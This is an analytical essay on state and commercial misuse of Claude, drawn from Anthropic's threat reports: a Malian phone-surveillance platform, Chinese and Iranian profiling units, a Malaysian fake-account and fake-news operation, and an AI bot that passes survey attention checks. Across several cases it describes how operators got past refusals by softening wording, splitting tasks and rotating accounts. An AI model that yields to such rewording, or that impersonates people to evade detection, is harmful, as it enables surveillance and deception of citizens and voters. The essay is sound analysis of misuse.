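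Phone companies could also be an obstacle if they insisted on a court order. Anthropic does not say how Lakana 360 gets data from their networks or whether they agreed to it. At least one company, SOTELMA, may have little freedom to object. In June 2026, Mali's communications minister announced that the state had become the majority shareholder of SOTELMA, the country's historic phone operator, through a purchase worth 160 billion CFA francs, according to aBamako's *Transition : Alhamdou Ag Ilyène révèle le rachat de la licence* (2026).

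This is a problem for any AI developer that relies on the law to restrain state customers. Scientific American reports that the Pentagon, for example, has demanded that AI be available for "all lawful purposes". That condition protects people only if a court or a legislature can find out what the AI is used for.

### How much of this anyone has confirmed

All public information about Lakana 360 seems to come from Anthropic. West African coverage, such as PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude*, quotes the company's report at length but no Malian official. A month later, AfriqueITNews' editorial *Le Mali a utilisé l'IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026) still relied on the same findings. Mali's government does not appear to have responded, and no independent investigator appears to have examined the system.

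The government's silence is weak evidence either way, because intelligence services rarely discuss their methods. Anthropic gives specific details, and it gains little from inventing a case in which its own safeguards failed. But it does not explain how it reached its conclusion about the consultant's employer, which is the most important part of its account.

Another of Anthropic's surveillance cases has better support. In June 2026 the company banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, had described an S2T product in 2023 from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. That product's features closely match what Anthropic saw, and the two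 accounts rely on different evidence.

A company made that brochure to sell its product, and it leaked because somebody in another country had a copy. A consultant building a system for one agency needs no brochure, and may not need an export licence or visits from a vendor's engineers, who might talk. Lakana 360 became public only because the consultant who built it used a model on Anthropic's servers.

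### Fewer people who could refuse

A government that wants to watch its population has traditionally needed a large workforce. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees by 1989, besides its informants. Some people in such an organisation may refuse an order, work slowly or warn a target. Others may talk to the press, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 when he exposed American surveillance programmes while working for a contractor. Most never do any of this, but an agency that fears it has to screen its staff and be careful about what it asks of them.

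The formula for the chance of a disaster among many users applies here too, except that this time large numbers protect the public. Suppose that each person who works on a secret system has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With fifty people, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%.$$

With one person it is 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and colleagues do not act independently, since an agency can intimidate all of them and one person's courage may encourage others. The direction of the effect is still plausible. One willing consultant is also easier to find than fifty willing engineers.

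Anthropic's other cases show AI taking over the work of analysts and translators. In one, an operator apparently working for the Chinese state used Claude to compile dossiers on religious figures, including Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The operator ran four streams of work at once, each with its own template. The templates covered the target's scandals and *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage that officials can exploit. The operator also gathered floor plans of religious buildings.

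Anthropic says this intelligence unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. If so, it is the clearest example of AI replacing people who might have objected. But the detailed case study describes only how the operator worked. It doesn't say how many analysts there used to be, how Anthropic knows about them, or whether they lost their jobs because of AI.

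The best example of Claude doing a translator's work comes from Syria. An operator who spoke no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deception for mistakes. The operator also had Claude search chatter in more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels for people who might be open to pressure, for instance because they were short of money. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. A human translator would have had to read all of this and would have understood its purpose.

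Iran's security services, however, still employ many people. One of the two Iranian units that Anthropic caught has seven departments as well as provincial offices. By its own account, it surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Its operators used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Both units fed information into Arman, a central case-management system. A person's file in Arman includes their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". AI added to Iran's existing bureaucracy, which still needs people to carry out the actions prescribed under that tab.

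In Mali, too, ANSE needs people to install and maintain Lakana 360, and officers to follow or detain the people the system picks out. AI removes the need for many of the people who could have obstructed the surveillance, but for fewer of those who could obstruct an arrest.

### What Claude refused and what it built

A model trained to refuse could in principle do some of what reluctant employees did by refusing such work. It might do better than they did, since a developer can make it refuse the same request from every government. But in Anthropic's cases, the refusals depended heavily on how the user described the task.

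Claude turned down the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it accepted many of their requests for surveillance software. It helped the Qom unit build a tool that unmasks the users of a messaging service, another that finds the person behind a phone number, and a Firefox extension that was disguised as a guide to prayer times and harvested people's identities from social networks. It built the other unit a web interface for Arman.

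Dual use explains part of this, because hospitals and law firms also order software that displays case files, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. But it doesn't explain the phishing page among the Qom unit's tools, a fake login screen designed to steal people's national ID details, which is hard to mistake for legitimate web development.

Dividing the work into small pieces also helped users get past refusals. Another Iranian operator made pages about censorship-evasion tools that gave malware only to visitors inside Iran, targeting people who were trying to protect themselves. Claude refused nine out of ten of this operator's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards did worse when the operator broke the project into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over later sessions.

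In a Chinese case, a user whom Anthropic identifies as a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user rewrote the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" and sorted them by treatment, such as stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning, or watching their movements and messages. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* attributes this to the Chinese government, but there is no public evidence that the police acted on the list, which may have been an exercise. In one of the three other operations that Anthropic grouped with this one, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. The three included one in which a state security bureau asked for the gathering point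 and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

Anthropic reports no refusals in the Malian case, which is surprising because a request to switch off the warrant check in a program that writes intelligence dossiers reveals more about its purpose than most of the Iranian requests did. A filter that processes one instruction at a time might treat the request as only a change to a setting. To recognise the purpose, a provider would have to review the whole project over weeks or months, which means reading far more of its customers' work. Identity verification would probably not have helped either, because the consultant may well have been who he said he was, and few identity checks cover a customer's clients.

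Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant from using Claude for further development but had no effect on Lakana 360 itself. Anthropic describes local models as part of the platform's design, though Axios seems to treat them as a response to the ban when it writes that Mali's government "ultimately just deployed" the platform with other models. The agency had reason to want local models even without a ban, because they spare it from sending intercepted calls to an American company. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some other banned users moved to open-source models when the company's enforcement became too much trouble. AfriqueITNews's conclusion that AI companies are powerless when states divert their tools is right for software already in use, although an earlier ban might have left ANSE with an unfinished system.

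### Whether cheaper surveillance changes who gets watched

Klein told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Anthropic's cases mostly support this. China pursued Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong before language models existed, and Iran has long watched its opponents abroad.

But this evidence is partly circular, because Anthropic often attributed an operation to a state by comparing the targets with that state's known priorities. It says, for example, that the religious dossiers "mapped precisely" onto the priorities of the Chinese bodies responsible for religion. An operation whose targets matched no state's known priorities would be harder to attribute, and might not appear among the state cases.

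AI could also let a government watch more people without changing whom it considers dangerous. Cost has limited repression, because an agency with a fixed budget investigates the people it considers most dangerous and leaves the rest alone. An office of ten analysts who each work 220 days a year and need two days to compile a file would finish 1,100 files a year. If AI compiled the files and an analyst spent ten minutes checking each one, the same office could finish more than 100,000. It may rank people exactly as it did before, but it would get much further down the list, to people who once went to a meeting or signed a petition.

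The Iranian unit's figure gives some idea of how tight the old limit was. Its 6,388 people a year come to about 18 a day, even though it has offices across the country. At that rate, the unit would need nearly 4,000 years to work through as many people as Mali has SIM cards. The comparison is rough, since the unit may have exaggerated or already used AI for some of the profiles, and a careful investigation is more useful than an automatic summary. There is also no evidence that ANSE has ordered dossiers on more than a small fraction of the numbers it can reach.

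Mass surveillance is older than generative AI. Governments have long been able to record phone calls in bulk, and vendors will sell them the equipment. Mali might have bought something similar to Lakana 360 if no consultant had been able to build it. This is a good objection to the claim that AI made the data collection possible. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI lowered the cost of surveillance, because a state that could afford to record everyone still couldn't afford to pay people to listen to all the recordings, connect them with other records and decide who deserved attention.

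The number of staff available for arrests and interrogations is still a limit, as the Iranian case suggests, but surveillance can help a few officers do more by showing them where to go. The Chinese "stability maintenance" users looked for citizens who were likely to file official grievances, so that the authorities could intercept them first. Stopping a few petitioners on their way takes fewer police than dealing with a crowd.

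Klein is probably right about the groups that governments single out, but the number of people they watch could still rise sharply. Nobody has published figures from before and after an agency adopted AI that would show whether it has. In Mali the distinction between being singled out and being watched is already less clear, because the system collects data about everyone with a phone before anyone chooses a target.

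### Living with surveillance that nobody can see

Someone whose phone Lakana 360 monitors would probably notice nothing. The system takes its data from the mobile networks, so it doesn't need to leave anything on the phone for an expert to find. Without a warrant, there may be no court file either. If officers later detain this person, they can give another reason, and a lawyer who suspects interception will struggle to prove it. The Chinese and Iranian operations were just as hard to detect from outside. Copying a public post leaves no trace on the author's account, and someone who installed the Firefox extension would have thought it was a guide to prayer times.

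This makes surveillance difficult to challenge in any forum. A court normally requires complainants to show that the state did something to them in particular, and hardly anyone can. Journalists and opposition politicians might raise the issue on everyone's behalf, but they are among the people with the most to fear from doing so.

People who only suspect they are under surveillance may still change what they do, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A civil servant might decide not to ring a reporter about a corrupt contract. Friends might stop discussing politics on the phone, or leave their phones at home when they meet, which software that searches for secret meetings could itself flag as suspicious. Someone might delete an encrypted app because having it seems riskier than speaking openly and saying nothing of interest. The effect also reaches people no officer has ever looked up, because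 a cautious person has to consider who else might be listening.

Such caution damages social order even if the agency never acts on a dossier. Voters learn less about their government when sources stop talking, and strangers find it harder to organise when they can't be sure each other's phones are safe. The caution is also hard to detect, because nobody counts the calls that people decide not to make. No study seems to have measured how Malians behave under Lakana 360. One would be hard to carry out, because the people most affected would have the most reason not to answer a researcher's questions.

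Anthropic's disclosure may have increased the fear. Most Malians had presumably never heard of the system before September 2026. Now anyone who follows the news can read that it covers every network and recognises voices, though it may not do either reliably. Keeping quiet would have been worse, because Malians could not have challenged a system they did not know about. But they still have no safe way to ask their government whether it may be listening to them.

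## A commercial election-manipulation platform in Malaysia

Anthropic's September 2026 report described a platform designed to influence what Malaysian voters read and who appeared to agree with it. This is an influence operation, a coordinated and usually disguised attempt to change what a public believes or how it acts. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that it says sold access to customers. The sales material advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but the platform was also disguised as a tool for cyber defence and countering disinformation.

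Influence sold as a service appeals to customers because they need no technical staff and can plausibly deny involvement if someone exposes the operation.

### How the parts fitted together

The platform's builders used Claude to turn census data, election data and millions of voter records into profiles of all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic does not say where the voter records came from. The profiles focused on race, religion and royalty, which are among the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. Political parties in many countries study constituencies in similar ways, and an honest campaign could have used this part of the platform.

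The platform ran more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. Each account behaved like a real user during a "warm-up" period before the operators put it to work, and the software kept renewing the accounts' cookies and IP addresses to make them harder for X to detect. The operators used Claude Code to build dashboards that tracked the likes and views the accounts produced for each target. Customers could cap the number of artificial views a target received.

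The platform also had its own news site, Malaysia Pulse, whose web address dates from 10 May 2026. Software copied articles from real Malaysian news outlets, Claude rewrote them several times, and the site published them under the names of invented reporters. The platform did the same with material from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed any sign of its origin, so readers could not tell it apart from the local news. A YouTube channel linked to the operation had published one video.

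Finally, the operators produced dossiers that imitated intelligence reports and contained allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude could not corroborate the allegations in its own research, and Anthropic says the operators invented them.

An operator could combine these parts, using the profiles to find a subject that will anger voters in a given seat, the news site or a dossier to provide what looks like a source, and the fake accounts to make it look as if people care. This is an inference from the platform's design. Anthropic gives no example of a story that went through the whole sequence, or of a message aimed at a particular constituency.

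### What Claude refused

Claude refused some requests and complied only partly with others. It recognised one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued to build the same thing.

Something similar happened in the Central African Republic, where Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator using Claude to run a propaganda operation through a local radio station. The operator asked for a system to score the station's staff, partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political criterion, the operator kept it under a neutral name. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

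In both cases, as with the Iranian surveillance units, Claude resisted most when the harm was visible in the text. It still helped build the Malaysian account network, although there are few legitimate uses for a thousand accounts that pose as different people and change IP addresses to escape detection.

### What nobody outside has confirmed

The dashboard for one senior Malaysian government official's account recorded engagement in the millions. Anthropic says it could not verify this figure, which comes from the operators' own tools. The vendor had a reason to exaggerate, since a customer who buys artificial views may have only the vendor's dashboard as evidence that they were delivered.

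Anthropic also saw a request to give the prime minister's account a million artificial views. It does not say who made the request or whether anyone fulfilled it. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* notes that Anthropic did not establish a link between the operation and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim or his office. Anthropic also did not say who paid for the work on Malaysia, when the operation ran, or which election it concerned, if any. The next general election is due by February 2028, according to Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude*.

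BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri does not appear to have replied in public. A different company, Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, which also goes by BBS, did reply after Halk TV's Turkish news story *"Türk şirket yapay zekayla seçimlere müdahale etti" iddiası! Malezya'da ortalık karıştı* mistakenly identified it as the firm in Anthropic's report. The company denied any connection with the web domains in the report beyond a similar name, in a statement that appears in DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*. There is no public evidence against it. The mistake shows a drawback of leaving investigations to AI companies, which can publicly accuse a firm without any procedure for hearing its side first.

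### What Category Two means

Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the six-category Breakout Scale. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, devised it for investigators who expose influence operations but usually have no reliable information about what the operators wanted to achieve, so it relies on what an outsider can observe. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can use it without measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed. They look at whether the content moved between platforms, moved between communities, and reached traditional media or policy debates.

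| Category | How far the content spread | Operations that Anthropic placed here |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Political posts in Kenya |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Malaysia; a French advertising agency's fake news sites; a network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Fake news in Bangladesh; Iranian state propaganda bodies; an operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
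| Four | Beyond social media, into the mainstream media | The Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | – |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence | – |

The Malaysian operation fits Category Two because it had assets on X, YouTube and its own website, but Anthropic found no evidence that real communities took up its content.

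The Bangladeshi operation got a higher rating even though one person ran it. Anthropic gave it that rating because videos matching its output appeared on several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. But Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published the output, and it found no evidence that the content reached a wider audience outside those accounts. If the operator or his associates controlled all of the channels, Category Two would fit better. A rating one category higher is therefore only weak evidence that more people saw an operation's content, and it doesn't show that more people believed it.

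### One person in Bangladesh and an advertising agency in France

The Bangladeshi operator lived in Gaibandha District and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. His program, fake_news_3.py, prompted Claude to produce batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image-generator prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. Other software turned the text into audio and video, and a separate script could schedule YouTube uploads a month ahead.

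The stories promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in Bangladesh's 2024 uprising, and attacked its opponents as foreign agents. The operator aimed them at the party's rural supporters who could not read well, and wanted them kept simple. "No one knows the news is fake," he wrote. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this.

The other operation was larger and more commercial. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Each site had an account on X, and at least 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, some original and some rewritten from the work of real journalists. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

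Only 318 of the network's articles, or 3.6 per cent, dealt with the Democratic Republic of Congo, but its Congolese news page became its most popular. These articles mostly supported the Congolese government's position, especially on minerals and on the conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers with a stake in the conflict paid for this coverage, though it could not confirm who they were and found no sign that a government was in charge.

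A person rewriting four articles a day, 220 days a year, would need about ten years to produce 8,913 articles, and would have to know some 20 languages. An agency can now do that work as a sideline. In Kenya, Anthropic found a marketer using the same template for political posts and for promoting shops.

LKM's sites averaged 127 articles each, but that is little evidence of their effect. Most of the articles that Anthropic examined got hardly any visible engagement. Anthropic can see operators plan and write material but not what happens after they publish it, so its findings on reach come from public sources, other companies' data and press reports. In its account, the operations with the widest real audiences already had a broadcaster. One was a Russian operation that supplied material to a radio station in the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had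 created and funded that station in 2017, so AI did not provide its audience.

### How well AI persuades people who are listening

Experiments in which people agree to talk to an AI provide a different sort of evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They wrote down the design and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results.

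In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or with a human who was trying to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final rating and the control group's.

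The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to finalists and semi-finalists of major international debating competitions. The debaters chose the ten positions and were paid to prepare. 43 of them returned for the second experiment after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
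|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children, though the canvassers had to work in text, which may not be their strongest medium.

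The likely cause is how much information the AI delivered. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Fake accounts on social media have to pass as human and usually write short posts, so they would lose most of the AI's advantage over experts. But an operator who could run a thousand accounts, each the equivalent of a coached debater, would still have more skilled persuaders than any campaign could afford to hire.

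The Malaysian accounts do not seem to have done anything like this. Anthropic describes them as producing likes and views, and does not mention long conversations with voters. The experiment also started with people who were already paying attention, which most influence operations fail to achieve. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that moved them by 13 points, average opinion among voters would move by 0.13 points. The results also do not show how long the change would last through months of a real campaign, with rival parties arguing back.

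The closest real case in Anthropic's report involves a network that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The network had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know Claude was writing the messages. A message from a friend gets attention that a stranger's post would not. Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

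### Fake crowds and limited demand

An operation may not need to win any arguments if it can make a view look popular. In a 2026 *Science* article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI personas with their own memories and identities could coordinate, adapt to how people respond and fake a consensus. People reasonably treat the opinions of others as evidence. Someone who sees dozens of apparently independent neighbours worrying about the same thing may start to worry too, even if every post is true or merely an opinion. Fake survey answers and fake comments in public consultations could have a similar effect on officials.

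The Malaysian platform had many accounts that looked independent, but Anthropic does not describe them as acting on their own initiative. An operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 came closer to that. Claude decided when more than 100 fake personas should comment on, like or share posts on Facebook and X, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Chatbot Used for Automated Political Messaging*. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but this is a weak measure because a fake persona can like a real person's post without that person noticing. None of the content went viral, though the operator was seeking long-term engagement rather than virality.

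Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that more and cheaper propaganda is unlikely to make much difference, because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were plentiful long before generative AI, yet most people see few of them, and those who see many tend to be looking for them. Additional stories would mostly compete for the same readers.

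Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election by combining a survey of nearly 1,500 Americans with data on the accounts they followed. They found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Russian accounts, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The campaign relied on human writers, so the study cannot rule out that AI would do better. It does show that a famous operation with a large output can fall far short of changing an election.

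The demand argument explains LKM's results well, since political news was already plentiful without its 8,913 articles. It also fits the Bangladeshi operation, which gave a party's committed supporters more of what they already wanted to hear. In such cases, cheap content doesn't win new supporters, but it can still do harm by keeping people angry or misinformed.

The argument is less convincing when applied to fake popularity, because view counts and approving comments appear beside posts that people were going to read anyway. It is also less convincing when applied to conversation, where Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects on people who began by disagreeing. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote before those experiments. But until someone shows that AI personas can get many strangers to talk to them outside an experiment, the evidence on mass persuasion favours the sceptics.

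### When a few readers are enough

Low view counts are good evidence that an operation failed if it needed a large audience, but some operations need only a few readers. For example, the operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, wrote files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic is inconsistent about the result. In its summary of trends, it mentions testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience.

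The Malaysian dossiers may have had a similar purpose. Anthropic does not say who was meant to read them, but a false allegation can do serious damage if it convinces a single newspaper editor or police officer. The artificial views could also work indirectly, because journalists and party officials may take a high view count as a sign of public support, and a platform's software may recommend a post that seems popular. LKM designed its articles partly to raise its sites' search rankings.

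A vendor of election manipulation also has an audience in its client. It can earn its fee by showing a politician's staff a dashboard with a million views, even if no voter saw the post. In that case the operation defrauds the client more than it manipulates the public, and its commercial success is not evidence that it influenced an election.

According to the abstract of *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the Breakout Scale suits operations that depend on going viral but has limits with others. It was not made for operations like these. Even if the UAE operation had changed a UN resolution, it could still have looked like a few hundred unconvincing accounts.

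None of this justifies assuming that hidden operations are succeeding. Treating the failures on record as a sign that better operations escape notice would make that assumption impossible to disprove, because a perfectly successful operation would look like genuine public opinion. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. For Malaysia, an investigator would want to compare constituencies that the operators targeted with similar ones that they left alone. The platform had profiles of every constituency, so the profiles alone don't show which ones were targeted, but the operators' records of what they posted, where and when might show this.

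The lack of evidence that the operation succeeded counts against mass persuasion, because if it had swayed hundreds of thousands of voters, some of them would probably have repeated its stories publicly. It is much weaker evidence against influence through a dossier handed privately to an official. The published cases also over-represent careless operators, just as they over-represent careless hackers.

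### Who could be held responsible

Whoever ordered the operation would bear much of the blame, but nobody has publicly identified a customer. Customers can easily hide their identity by buying influence through a foreign company. The vendor presumably knows who its customer was, but it is in Turkey, and Malaysian authorities would probably need Turkish help to question it or obtain its payment records.

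The main forum so far is the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the national regulator. After Anthropic published its report, the MCMC said it was examining the claims. By 17 November 2026 it was seeking details from Anthropic to establish who was behind the operation, according to ABC Color's *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por presunta operación para manipular a votantes* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia seeks details from Anthropic over AI influence campaign* reports that the MCMC would then decide whether to take legal action. The government named the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 and the Online Safety Act 2025 as laws it might use.

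On 23 November the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the investigation had made no progress because Anthropic had not responded. An opposition member complained that she had given the same answer on 11 November. Malaysiakini, which reported the exchange in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, said it had asked Anthropic for comment. Anthropic may have a good reason for the delay, such as privacy law or the lack of a formal legal demand. But if the deputy minister is right, Anthropic had been transparent without being accountable in Bovens's sense, because it had voluntarily disclosed the operation but had not answered the one public body that was asking it questions.

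The operators had tried to get a contract from the MCMC, apparently without success. The MCMC also belongs to the communications ministry of a government whose leader was the subject of the request for a million views. Neither fact is evidence of wrongdoing, but an independent inquiry would be easier to trust. When the same opposition member asked about the views, Teo told him they were a separate issue from the allegations in Anthropic's report. The request is in that report, although Anthropic does not claim that anyone carried it out.

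Anthropic's responsibility is harder to judge. It detected the account itself, banned it and published technical details that others could use to find the rest of the network. But it also supplied the tool the operators used to build the platform, and its safeguards failed when they chose softer words. Providers would have less reason to fix such weaknesses if they faced no questions about misuse, but they might stop disclosing cases if they were punished for every one they disclosed.

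X could probably settle more of the open questions than anyone else. It should be able to tell when each fake account appeared, whether there were really a million views, and whether real people replied. Yet the ministry's reported answers to parliament focus on Anthropic. As OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes, operators usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts and rarely stick to one platform, so each company sees only part of what they do. Sharing information helps, as when Anthropic found the Kenyan operation because OpenAI had tipped it off about a repeat offender.

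Malaysia is drafting a law on AI governance, which the communications ministry says will strengthen oversight and accountability. Such a law could require a provider to answer the regulator's questions within a fixed time. It would be much harder to enforce against a vendor in Istanbul, and impossible to enforce against the customer until someone identifies them.

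## AI answers in opinion polls and public consultations

The Malaysian platform's fake accounts could make an opinion look popular on social media. Governments have better ways to learn what people think, including opinion polls and public consultations, in which anyone can comment on a proposed rule. Both now happen largely online, where a language model can answer in place of a person.

This harm could easily go unnoticed because fake answers look like real ones and people normally use polls to check whether opinion has changed. Election forecasts can eventually be checked against the vote, but there is no comparable way to find out that a poll about immigration or a new tax was wrong.

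### A program that takes surveys

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that completes online surveys by itself. He described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2025. One part of the program reads each survey page, including images and video, and enters the answers with simulated mouse movements, reading pauses and typing errors. The other part is a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini in Westwood's work, that chooses the answers.

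Before each survey, the program randomly draws a persona's age, gender, race, education, income, home state and party, using probabilities from census estimates. The model receives this persona, its own earlier answers and about 500 words of general instructions, which contain no guidance on particular questions. The answers were consistent with each other. Richer personas reported higher rents, and an 88-year-old mother of three spent no time at children's sports events because her children had grown up.

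Westwood then gave 300 personas 20 attention checks each. Pollsters use these questions to catch careless people and simple bots, for example by telling respondents to choose a particular option. The program made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. It was less convincing on geography, naming 74.8 per cent of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high.

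One extra instruction was enough to slant the answers. Without one, 86 per cent of personas named China as America's main military rival. After Westwood told the model never to answer negatively about China, the share fell to 12 per cent. An instruction to favour the Republicans raised support for their 2028 presidential candidate from 38 to 97 per cent. The personas still reported much the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed a problem.

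The program could also distort research without any such instruction, by inferring the researcher's hypothesis and giving answers that fit it. In an earlier experiment with human participants, 50 per cent supported a military strike on a non-democracy and 41 per cent on a democracy. Westwood's program gave 57 and 23 per cent, making the effect under study look almost four times as large.

To save time, Westwood generated these answers without the part of the program that types and moves the mouse, so the pass rate measures only the program's answers, not how it behaved on the page. He showed separately that the complete program could fill in a survey on Qualtrics, a widely used survey service, but he did not test it on a commercial survey panel.

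### How few answers can change a result

Suppose that 1,000 people answer a poll, and candidate A leads candidate B by 510 to 490. Someone adds 21 fake answers for B, who now leads by 511 to 510. The fakes' share of the sample is

$$\frac{21}{1000+21}\approx 2.1\%.$$

Westwood estimates that his program can complete a typical survey for about $0.05, so these answers would cost about a dollar. If the survey paid $1.50 per response, the attacker would profit by about $30.

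Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average, and between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

A careful reader would treat 510 to 490 as a tie, because the margin of error for a poll of 1,000 people is about three points on each candidate's share. Averaging several polls tends to cancel out random errors, but not an attacker's answers, which all push the same way. In Westwood's simulated attack on five polls in a series of ten, fewer than 30 fake answers out of 1,500 in each of the five could make a narrow lead in the average look like a tie.

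The hardest part for an attacker is getting into the sample. A company that keeps a panel of regular respondents invites only some of them to each survey. If it invites one member in fifty, an attacker needs about 1,050 accounts, roughly as many as the Malaysian platform ran on X, to place 21 answers. The attacker needs far fewer when a pollster accepts anyone who clicks on a link or an advertisement. Westwood considers this method, called river sampling, the most exposed. He thinks polls that choose people through random telephone numbers or home addresses are probably immune, because nobody can volunteer for them. Face-to-face interviews are also hard to fake this way.

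### How common AI respondents are

Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass as a survey respondent, but did not show that many agents were doing so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected in a panel, where an agent would need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, but their point about panels is sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly fair, since he published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

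Prolific also funded a study that found little sign of AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers. It flagged about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were so poor that the study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, attributes them to older scripted bots. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and did not let outside researchers examine its tool.

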